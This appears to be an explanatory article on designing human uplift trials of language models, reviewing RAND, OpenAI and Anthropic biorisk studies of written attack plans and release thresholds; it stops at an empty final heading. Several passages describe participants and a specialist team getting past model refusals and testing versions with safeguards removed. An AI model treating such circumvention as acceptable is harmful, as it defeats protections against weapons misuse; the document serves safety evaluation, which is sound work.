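# Designing human uplift studies of large language models: which conditions, people and causal pathways to test

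## What a human uplift study measures

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better or worse people do a task with access to an AI system than without it. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions and follows written instructions. In the simplest design, researchers recruit volunteers, randomly give some of them access to the model, set everyone the same task and compare the two groups' results. The method comes from medicine, where the randomised controlled trial (RCT) is the usual way to establish that a treatment works.

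Researchers have run such studies on beneficial uses of models, including programming, legal work, customer service and medicine, and on harmful ones, including biological threats and cyberattacks. Developers and governments increasingly draw on the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards, according to *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with people who run these trials.

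The word "uplift" suggests an improvement, but access to a model may leave performance unchanged or make it worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of recommendations for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, avoids the term for this reason and notes that organisations use it differently. The UK AI Safety Institute uses "uplift study" to mean an assessment of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift, and OpenAI has applied the word to the difference between one version of a model and the next. The term is still in use, and in its neutral sense it means the effect of access on performance, whether positive, negative or zero.

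### Why evaluators test people as well as models

Most evaluations of AI involve no human participants. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, which a program usually marks, and an evaluator can easily rerun it on every new model. In red-teaming, people try to draw harmful output from a model, but there is no comparison group to show what they could have done without the model.

A good answer from a model is only part of what a person needs to complete a task. The user has to ask a useful question, notice when the reply is wrong, and then carry out the work, which in a laboratory may take practical skill that is hard to put into words. A user who fails at any of these steps, or who ignores good advice, may achieve less than the model's capabilities suggest.

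*ChatBench* (2025) measured that gap by comparing the accuracy of models alone, people alone and people with models on the same benchmark questions. In some cases people with a model did significantly better than people without one and significantly worse than the model by itself. The researchers then fitted a linear model to predict the pairs' accuracy on each question from how the person and the model had each done alone. The predictions correlated with the pairs' actual accuracy at 0.55 when users had first answered unaided, and at 0.63 when they went straight to the model, so the solo scores accounted for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the variation between questions. The prediction would probably be worse on tasks that take days and leave more for the person to do, because on benchmark questions a user can simply copy the model's answer.

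*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) focuses on tools that recommend a decision to a doctor, where the outcome of interest is the patient's. Such a tool can affect the patient only by changing what the doctor decides, so a trial may find no effect because the tool presents good advice badly. The paper's formal framework covers tools that give a single recommendation, which excludes language models, but Wang and Baiocchi argue that the same reasoning about human behaviour applies.

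### Uplift as a causal effect

Statisticians define a causal effect with potential outcomes. Take one participant, and write Y(model access) for the score she would get with the model and Y(comparison) for the score she would get under the comparison condition. The effect of access on her is the first minus the second. Nobody can observe both, since she does the task in one condition or the other. For a whole population, however, the average effect is a difference between two averages, and a trial can estimate each of them from a different group of people:

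uplift = E[Y(model access)] − E[Y(comparison)]

Here E is the average over the people the study is about. Random assignment lets the researcher use the two group means in this formula. Because chance alone decides who gets the model, the groups have, on average, the same skill, motivation, experience with AI and unmeasured traits. The comparison group's mean therefore estimates what the model group would have scored without the model. If participants chose for themselves, more able or eager people might choose the model, and their advantage would be mistaken for the model's effect.

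Random assignment balances the groups only on average, so the groups in a small trial can still differ by chance. The confidence interval around the estimate reflects that risk. The argument also assumes that one participant's assignment does not affect another's result, and that everyone given "the model" gets the same thing. Language models make both assumptions harder to satisfy, as the practitioners' accounts below illustrate.

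Researchers can also express uplift as a ratio, E[Y(model access)] divided by E[Y(comparison)]. When success is rare, the ratio can seem alarming even though the difference seems negligible. Suppose 400 novices attempt a hard task, half of them with a model. Six of the 200 with the model succeed, as do two of the 200 without it. The success rates are 3 per cent and 1 per cent, so the difference is two percentage points and the ratio is three. Both estimates are imprecise, with approximate 95 per cent confidence intervals of −0.7 to 4.7 points for the difference and about 0.6 to 15 for the ratio. The trial is therefore compatible with a model that slightly hinders people and with one that makes success many times more likely.

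Whether the difference between two success rates or their ratio matters more depends on the decision. An increase of two percentage points means twenty more expected successes if a thousand people would attempt some harmful act, but only 0.2 if ten would. Calculating either number from the ratio also requires the base rate. The base rate limits how large the ratio can be. If 40 per cent of the comparison group succeed, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5. A rule that sets the danger threshold at a fivefold increase can therefore never trigger on a task that more than a fifth of the comparison group completes. Reporting both success rates avoids most of this confusion.

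### The offer, the use and the model's own ability

The formula does not specify what "model access" means. Participants assigned to the model group are offered the model, but they use it to different degrees. Some will consult it at every step, some will try it twice and return to a search engine, and a few may never open it. An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone by assigned group, whether or not they used the model or finished the study, so it estimates the effect of the offer. Its main advantage is that it keeps the randomised groups intact. Dropping participants who ignored the model would upset the balance between groups, because those who remain may be keener than the comparison group. The analysis must also include participants who drop out, so the team must decide beforehand how to treat missing results.

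The effect of using the model, as opposed to being offered it, is usually measured as the complier average causal effect, which is the average effect among people who use the model if offered it and otherwise do not. In the simplest case, the analyst divides the intention-to-treat effect by the difference between the groups in the proportion of people who used the model. In the invented trial, if only 100 of the 200 people with access used the model and nobody in the comparison group did, the effect of the offer is still two points and the effect among users is 2 ÷ 0.5, or four points. The division is valid only if the offer changes results through use alone. It would mislead if, for example, people without the model were discouraged by learning their assignment and tried less hard.

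*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends intention-to-treat as the primary analysis, with the effect among users as a check. Intention-to-treat suits questions about ordinary deployment, where uptake will vary. It is less suited to questions about a determined attacker, who would presumably use whatever helped. Even the effect among users is only a rough guide to what an attacker would gain, because it describes the volunteers who took up the model in the trial, and they may have little else in common with an attacker. If people in the comparison group use a chatbot at home, the measured effect of offering the model shrinks towards zero, however useful the model is.

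Uplift also differs from the model's own capability, which a benchmark measures without any user. A highly capable model can produce no uplift when people cannot elicit its ability, could already do the task, or face an obstacle that advice cannot remove. A weaker model may help a novice a good deal if it supplies the one fact they were missing. A null result in a trial is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks knowledge, and a high benchmark score does little to show that access to the model changes what people do.

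All of these effects can change with practice. Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect, which compares a person's first assisted decision with no assistance, from the habituation effect, which compares someone who has had assistance all along with someone receiving it for the first time. Their sum is the global effect, the difference between assistance on every decision and assistance on none. A tool can therefore slow people down at first but help once they have learned its faults, or help at first but do harm later if they stop checking it. Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which compares the performance of people who lose the tool after long use with that of people who never had it. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed dealt with this kind of adaptation.

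An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice with generative AI might show little uplift, while the same person might succeed after six months of learning. But many volunteers have used chatbots for years before the first session, so a trial can seldom observe a true first use.

### The estimand and the choices that fix it

An estimand is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists its parts as the population, the treatment, the comparator, the outcome and any conditioning variables (characteristics that restrict the estimate to a subgroup). A team should write down the estimand before collecting data. Otherwise, the team could see the results and then choose whichever looks best among the effect of offering access to the model, the effect among people who used it and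 the effect in a favourable subgroup.

Five design choices largely determine the estimand of a human uplift study. The first is the system, which includes the model's version, the supporting software, the prompts and training that help people draw out the model's ability, and whether safeguards are in place. These are all part of the treatment, so a trial of a public chatbot that refuses dangerous questions estimates a different effect from a trial of the same model with its refusals removed.

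Uplift is always relative to an alternative, so the result depends on what the comparison group can use. The wet-lab trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomised 153 novices to the internet alone or to the internet plus language models, so it estimated what models add to internet access. The same models might have looked far more useful if the comparison group had no internet, and far less useful if it could consult an expert.

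The population is the set of people about whom the team wants to draw a conclusion. In misuse studies, it nearly always differs from the sample. The causal pathway is the chain of steps by which access is supposed to change the outcome, such as finding information, forming a plan or correcting a failed attempt. A study of written plans can detect help with planning but will miss help with execution. The action space is everything participants may do to complete the task, including which tools they may use, whom they may ask, what they may buy and how long they have. These restrictions can themselves limit uplift. If participants have an hour and the model's advice takes a day to follow, the measured effect will be close to zero.

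Changing any of these choices changes the question, so two sound trials of the same model can measure different uplifts without contradicting each other.

### What practitioners say goes wrong

Researchers commonly sort an experiment's weaknesses by the kind of validity they threaten. Construct validity is how well the study's tasks, measures and conditions match what the researchers mean to study. Internal validity is how well the study meets the assumptions needed to attribute a difference in results to the model. External validity is how far the effect carries over to other people, settings and outcomes.

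Paskov and colleagues used these categories to organise what practitioners told them. Between July and August 2025 they approached 53 experts, found through published studies and referrals, and interviewed the 16 who agreed. The interviews covered 16 distinct studies. Nine had been published, four were under review, and the teams did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. Six concerned biology or biological risk, and seven aimed at least in part to assess whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Fifteen were randomised trials with at least one group that had a model and one that did not. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

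Two annotators coded each transcript, and the team grouped the results into nine problems.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Validity at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Tasks cover only some of the routes to an outcome and may be unrealistic | Construct |
| Control conditions | AI is already part of everyday tools, so "without AI" has no obvious meaning | Construct |
| Recruitment | Attackers do not volunteer and specialists are expensive, so others stand in for them | External |
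| AI literacy | Participants differ in their skill with models, and that skill is changing | Internal, external |
| Intervention fidelity | The provider alters the model or its filters during the study | Construct, internal |
| Interference | Participants share what they learn, or the comparison group uses a model anyway | Internal |
| Expectancy effects | Participants know whether they have a model, and their expectations affect the result | Internal, external |
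| Documentation | Security and commercial secrecy keep the methods out of print | External |
| Interpretation | Readers carry a result over to later models, users and decisions | External |

Most of these have precedents in older fields. Paskov and colleagues consider only intervention fidelity specific to language models. A drug keeps the same composition throughout a trial, but one interviewee described a model that began to refuse more requests while keeping the same name. If such a change affects everyone in the model group equally, the trial can still soundly estimate a causal effect, but the effect is that of a system that changed during the study. If some participants get the new version while others still have the old one, the comparison itself becomes less reliable.

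Interference is more likely than in a drug trial because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, whereas patients in a control group, as one interviewee pointed out, can rarely obtain the drug. Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, network blocks and an "amnesty" after the study in which participants could admit to cheating without penalty. Longer and more realistic studies make both problems more likely, so improving external validity often reduces internal validity.

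The interpretation problem comes from what the study estimates. One interviewee distinguished how well people can use a model for a task now from how well they could use it after a few years of public access, once they were used to it. A trial measures current performance, but a release decision often depends on the later performance. Statistical adjustment can't close that gap, although training participants beforehand may narrow it.

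The interviews are better evidence that these problems occur than of how often they occur. Ten of the 16 experts had worked on a single study, 14 were at American institutions, and only one worked for an AI company. RAND first circulated the findings in March 2026 as a working paper, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, which may not have been formally edited or peer reviewed. The interviews do describe studies that nobody outside the teams will otherwise read about.

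### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a checklist for handling such difficulties, with 33 guidelines under five principles: the three validities already described, statistical conclusion validity (whether the data support the claimed size and certainty of an effect) and transparency. Many of the guidelines come from medicine, psychology and economics, but the combination is new. The paper describes the framework as not yet validated, meaning there is no evidence so far that teams who follow it produce better studies.

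Much of the advice is about what a team should commit to before the first participant starts. The team should publicly register its protocol and analysis plan, and later report every departure from them. It should name one primary outcome, or a composite with justified weights, along with the smallest effect the trial could detect and the smallest that would matter in practice. The scoring rules should be final and identical for both groups, because it is tempting to redefine quality once results come in. The plan should also name any subgroups of interest, such as people with more or less experience of AI.

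The guidelines also call for a theory of change, a written description of the causal pathway from a feature of the model, through the behaviour it alters, to the outcome. The team should add the expected direction and size of the effect, the theory's assumptions, and the ways the intervention might fail, with a means of detecting each. One possible failure is that people don't use the model. If the team has planned to log usage, it can tell whether a null result came from people ignoring the model or from people using it without benefit, which would justify quite different conclusions.

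For new causal claims, the guidelines set the p-value threshold at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. They also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. By the standard formula, a trial with two equal groups needs between about 330 and 590 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an effect at the stricter threshold. The median study in the interviews had 110 participants. A trial of that size would detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations about one time in four at the stricter threshold, and a little more than half the time at the usual one.

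This trade-off is awkward for a misuse study, because missing a real effect and releasing a dangerous model may be the worse mistake. The guidelines reduce the problem by asking for effect sizes with confidence intervals and by treating p-values as graded evidence. A safety team would do well to check the upper end of the interval before being reassured by a result that falls short of the threshold.

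The guidelines supply a template for the final claim. It includes the population and task, the access that participants were assigned, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison and the period, followed by a statement of where further evidence is needed. For the invented trial, the claim would read roughly as follows: among novices attempting this task over one week, assignment to the model alongside a search engine changed the success rate by an estimated two percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.7 to 4.7), compared with a search engine alone. The template has no separate place for the causal pathway or the action space, so both have to go into the description of the task, where a hurried reader is likely to miss them.

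## Two early studies of written attack plans: RAND and OpenAI, 2024

By mid-2023 researchers had shown that chatbots would discuss biological weapons, but they had not shown that this gave anyone an advantage over a search engine. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early exercise in which small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The exercise had no comparison group that used only the internet, so it could not measure uplift.

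In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI published studies six days apart that tested whether people plan a biological attack better with a language model and the internet than with the internet alone. Neither study found a statistically significant difference, but they used very different conditions, so their null results support different conclusions.

### RAND's fifteen teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise with 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a firm with biosecurity expertise. They worked in 15 teams of three, which RAND called cells. Each cell played a group of attackers in one of four scenarios: a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, or a private military company.

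The main comparison used 12 of the cells. In each scenario, one cell had the internet only, one had the internet and a model RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND withheld the models' names to avoid misleading readers about particular products, and said only that they dated from summer 2023. The suggested mix for a cell was a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. The members were experienced researchers, though not all knew much about bioterrorism. Each cell had seven weeks to write an operational plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

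Eight judges, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (catastrophic flaws) to 9 (flawless). They scored alone at first, then met for two days to hear the reasons for the lowest and highest scores before settling on their own. The biologists rated biological feasibility and the security specialists rated operational feasibility, and RAND combined the two as a geometric mean:

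viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. Scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

The internet-only cells averaged 3.52 and the cells with a model averaged 3.30, a difference of −0.22 points (p = 0.64). Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was significant. No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7.

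With only twelve plans, the estimate of the model's effect is imprecise. The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.8 points, so the model could have made plans noticeably worse or noticeably better. One cell's behaviour could also shift the comparison, because the internet-only group had only four cells. The lowest-scoring of these used the first page of its plan to dispute the premise of its scenario.

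RAND added two cells whose members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both cells had access to a model, and their plans ranked last and third from last among the 15. These rankings don't show whether models help novices, because no similar cell worked without one.

### How refusals entered the treatment

RAND tested models with their safeguards in place. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. LLM B discussed an attack more readily, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards, collecting answers in small pieces and checking them. One cell thought the model might have slowed its work.

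RAND therefore estimated the effect of a model with safeguards, used by people who had a two-page introduction to prompting and getting past refusals. That is a reasonable effect to estimate when deciding whether the chatbots of summer 2023 were making attacks easier to plan, but it is a poor guide to what the models could have produced without safeguards. Mouton and colleagues nevertheless concluded that planning such an attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier". The scores alone cannot support that conclusion. The chat logs offer some support, as the researchers found nothing in them that gave a meaningful advantage over the internet, but the logs show only what the models produced with safeguards in place.

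Because the original teams were struggling, RAND added another cell during the exercise, with people skilled at getting past a model's refusals. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest in the study. However, only four judges scored it, and they did not hold the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the logs and interviews, the cell seemed to owe its score to careful reading of the scientific literature and very little to the model. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. If so, a trial needs many more teams, or more uniform ones, to detect a modest effect of access.

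### OpenAI's experts and students

In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues studied individuals and gave them hours to work, whereas RAND had given weeks. They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4.

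Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing more of the agent), formulation (preparing it for use) and release. Each task was about a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into one usable plan. Participants had five hours and typically took about three.

Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the detail needed to carry them out) and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants how difficult they found each task.

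| Mean gain with GPT-4, in points | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

OpenAI found no clear change in innovation, time or difficulty, and none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. It described the result as "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It was unsure what the gain in completeness meant, because language models write at length and people searching the web do not always note down every detail they find.

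Although RAND and OpenAI published their studies separately, the two are not fully independent because both relied on Gryphon. Gryphon supplied 18 of the participants and two of the judges in RAND's study. For OpenAI's study, it designed the tasks and marking scheme, trained the participants and provided the expert graders. If Gryphon's specialists were wrong about what makes a plan dangerous, both studies could share the mistake.

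### Two cohorts, two versions of GPT-4

The experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', but the two cohorts used different versions of GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 helps experts more. The students had standard GPT-4, equivalent to the version OpenAI sold to developers as gpt-4-0613. The experts had a research-only version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. OpenAI restricted that version to vetted experts, who worked under supervision at a secure site.

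| Participants in each condition | Internet only | Internet and standard GPT-4 | Internet and research-only GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Students | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The zeros are the problem. Write u(cohort, version) for the uplift over the internet alone. The gap between the two gains in accuracy, 0.88 − 0.25 = 0.63 points, then has two parts:

- effect of the version, among experts: u(experts, research-only) − u(experts, standard)
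- effect of expertise, with the standard version: u(experts, standard) − u(students, standard)

Both parts contain u(experts, standard), which nobody measured, so the whole gap could come from the missing refusals, from expertise, or from any mixture of the two.

There is some evidence that the version mattered. A keyword search found refusals or technical errors in about 10 per cent of student conversations and 1 per cent of expert ones, and students spent time trying to get around the safeguards. When OpenAI used GPT-4 itself to look for such problems, the difference was smaller, at 28 responses against 17. The research-only version also gave longer lists and cited web sources more readily, though some of the sources were invented. About half the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended,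 with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts.

OpenAI's next study, described in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), avoided this confound by randomly assigning both experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only version of GPT-4o. This let OpenAI compare experts with novices using the same version, and compare versions among people with similar expertise.

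### What a score on a written plan measures

Neither study asked anyone to make anything, for obvious reasons. If a successful attack needs an adequate plan, its probability is

P(success) = P(adequate plan) × P(successful execution, given an adequate plan)

Both studies concern the first factor. If a model doubles the chance of an adequate plan, it also doubles the chance of success, however low that was, but only if it leaves execution unchanged. The model might improve execution by helping someone work out why an experiment failed. It might also give someone a plan they don't understand and can't adapt when something goes wrong. A score on the plan misses both effects, so it can overstate or understate how much the model changes the chance of success.

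The two scoring systems also measured different things. RAND's viability score is experts' forecast of whether a plan would work, which no one can check against attempts. OpenAI's accuracy score is closer to an exam mark. A participant who missed a preliminary step earned nothing for more advanced steps in that part of the answer. This rule makes sense if the mistake would stop the work, but Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score much like someone who knew nothing. A real attacker might find and correct the error. OpenAI's completeness score also gave credit for "tacit information", which is hard to assess on paper because a participant can copy out the description of a technique without being able to perform it.

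A weak plan shows that its writer was not ready to proceed. How much more it shows depends on whether planning is the main obstacle. OpenAI found step-by-step methods and troubleshooting advice online more easily than it had expected. Since bioterrorism is still rare, it reasoned that the obstacle is probably something else, such as laboratory access or specialist expertise. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study linking access to information through language models to the later steps of an attack.

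Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that this reasoning puts too much weight on tacit knowledge. They say much of what a determined person needs can be put into words, and report that three models from 2024 gave them accurate guidance for recovering a live virus. If they are right, a good written plan helps an attacker more than RAND's and OpenAI's caveats imply. But their evidence comes from their own conversations with the models, so it does not show what a novice would have achieved with or without the same guidance.

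Developers continued to use written plans, which are much safer to test than laboratory work. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a trial in which teams of two planned an attack over six hours, again with no significant uplift. Anthropic has also used such plans in trials that inform its release decisions.

### The dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI tested each measure separately for each task and each cohort. When there is no real difference, a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive one time in twenty, and ten independent tests give at least one about 40 per cent of the time. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For the ten tests of accuracy (five tasks in two cohorts), the threshold falls to 0.005, and for all fifty tests across the five measures, to 0.001. No difference was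 significant after the correction. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, considered the correction a mistake. He argued that it suits a search through many unrelated possibilities, whereas this study had one obvious question from the start, whether the model made people more accurate. He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen only one time in 32 if each result were a coin toss.

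The coin-toss argument is weaker than it looks because the same 50 experts did all five tasks. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include better biologists, it would tend to lead on every task. The objection to the correction is stronger. A gain in total accuracy is a single result, and it makes little sense to discount it because OpenAI also asked people how difficult the tasks felt. But a single uncorrected test is justified only if it was chosen in advance, and OpenAI listed five measures without naming one as primary. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which can detect only improvement and make it easier to call a gain significant. The footnote is best read as suggestive evidence that GPT-4 improved accuracy. Marcus himself wanted a larger group of experts and one preregistered test.

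Marcus and OpenAI also disagreed about the high scores. OpenAI used an accuracy score of at least 8 as a rough threshold for concern, and again found no significant difference in how many answers reached it. Marcus pointed to the formulation task, where four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it, a fourfold increase. With so few high scores, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in GPT-4's favour about 17 per cent of the time. The result justifies a larger study but is weak evidence of a fourfold effect.

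### What "not significant" licensed

A non-significant result can rule out a dangerous effect only if the study is large enough to detect one. By the standard formula, with 25 people in each group, OpenAI had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations on a single one-sided test, or about one standard deviation if it corrected for ten tests. It could easily have missed a smaller gain. OpenAI wrote that missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, but the Bonferroni correction makes a miss more likely.

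In the RAND report, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Yet Walsh quotes RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, and he suggests that this overstates what a study of planning alone can show. The study supported a narrower claim, that 12 teams' plans showed no clear benefit from two models with safeguards, though a gain of up to about 0.8 points remained plausible.

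The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, makes the same overstatement. It describes a small written-plan trial as not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither of the two models compared offers novices material uplift. The trial compared one model with the other, so it could not have shown how much either helps beyond what the internet already provides.

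Even the narrower claims apply only to the models tested, which developers have since surpassed. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that by August 2025, research versions of OpenAI's downloadable models and several competitors all seemed able to bring together relevant information across the five stages OpenAI used in 2024. That evaluation had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift. Two months earlier, OpenAI's head of safety systems had said he expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it would not wait for a biological threat event before deciding what level of safeguards was sufficient.

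## Anthropic's trials for release decisions, 2024 to 2026

RAND and OpenAI ran their 2024 studies to find out whether language models were making attacks easier to plan. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs similar studies to help decide what safeguards a new model needs. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework from 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability and the protections required at each. Each level describes who might gain help and with what, which determines much of a trial's design.

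### A laboratory pilot with eight people

In 2024 Anthropic ran a small trial in a real laboratory, which it later described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. There was no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people have suggested.

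This evidence is weak, because basic protocols test only the tacit knowledge they require. The tasks were also too easy to reveal much about the model, since people who succeed without it leave little room for it to help. The sample was tiny as well. If four people had Claude and four did not, and each either passed or failed, the result would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold only if everyone with Claude passed and everyone without it failed. Anthropic described the pilot as inconclusive about uplift and later co-sponsored a larger laboratory study.

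### The Claude Opus 4 trial and ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In the system card, the report on testing released with the model, Anthropic defined the threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them.

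Much of the design follows from that wording. The phrase "basic technical backgrounds" implies testing novices, and "significantly help" implies a comparison with what the same people could do otherwise. The policy's baseline for that comparison is the tools of 2023, while the trial's was the internet. Participants had to write a complete plan because creating or obtaining a weapon takes many steps. The decision was about whether the model needed stronger safeguards, so testing it with safeguards in place would have assumed part of the answer.

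Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had "basic internet resources", while the other groups also had a version of Claude with no safeguards and with extended reasoning and research tools. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

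The internet-only group scored 25 ± 13 per cent on average, the group with Opus 4 scored 63 ± 13 per cent, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42 ± 11 per cent. Anthropic reported these as uplifts of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. On the same rubric, the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times. The graders found that every participant made at least one critical failure, meaning an error serious enough to defeat a plan.

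In a footnote to its 2025 article, Anthropic presented this as an update to a similar experiment from 2023, evidently RAND's, and attributed the different result to better models. Better models probably explain part of the difference, but RAND's study also differed in its safeguards, time limit and scoring, any of which could have changed the result. The rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 is better evidence of progress, because Deloitte scored both using the same rubric.

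Before the trial, Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, which Anthropic considered close enough to 2.8 that it could not rule out ASL-3 for the model. It did rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4.

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models for three days and found substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the process. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks that it did without human help, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic had set as a positive sign of ASL-3 capability. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections as a "precautionary and provisional action", a phrase quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*. The protections included classifiers, programs that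 monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous information. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* described the launch as the first real test of the company's policy.

### Recruiting for a threshold about experts

Once a model has ASL-3 protections, another novice trial matters less to the release decision. The next threshold, ASL-4, depended on whether a model could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Such a programme already employs trained scientists, so a novice's gain is little guide to how much the model would help it.

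For Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic recruited experts with doctoral-level training and asked them to write a step-by-step protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte designed the trial and the rubric, which included 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic stated in advance that an uplift above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the model group, would be an important sign of growing capability. The model group scored 0.668, an uplift of 1.97, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. Earlier uplifts on this task were 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7.

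Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The published figures imply that the comparison group did better with the extra time, scoring about 0.34, against about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic rightly calculated uplift by dividing the score with each model by the score of that trial's comparison group. This ratio still depends on the time limit. It rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, although the score with the model rose from 0.498 to 0.668.

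In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and replaced these capability thresholds with two others. CB-1 covered known chemical and biological weapons and kept the wording about people with basic technical backgrounds. CB-2 covered significantly helping threat actors, such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic first applied both in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

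The card includes another virology protocol trial, in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons or biodefence expertise had 16 hours over three days. Twelve used Mythos Preview with safeguards off, ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and six used only the internet. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview group wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, but nobody produced a complete one.

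An average of 4.3 would have met the threshold of 4.5 set for Opus 4.5. By then Anthropic had lowered the threshold to 1.8, or 10 per cent of the 18 possible failures, and had reclassified the task as a test of known weapons, which fall under CB-1. Both changes can be defended, because the protocol was already published and a single critical failure would be enough to ruin the work. But a stricter threshold also makes a result less likely to count as notable, and Anthropic did not explain why it chose 10 per cent.

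Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the protocol five times without a human participant. The attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all ranked at or above the middle of the range for people using the model. The biologists seem to have added little to what the model could do alone on this task, so the trial is a poor guide to what expertise adds.

For CB-2, ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview to develop catastrophic scenarios. Outside experts judged whether the resulting plans were workable and found serious gaps in all of them. Anthropic called this an uplift trial but described no comparison group, so the experts could only guess how much of each plan the biologist would have produced without the model.

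### Claude Mythos 5 and the substitution test

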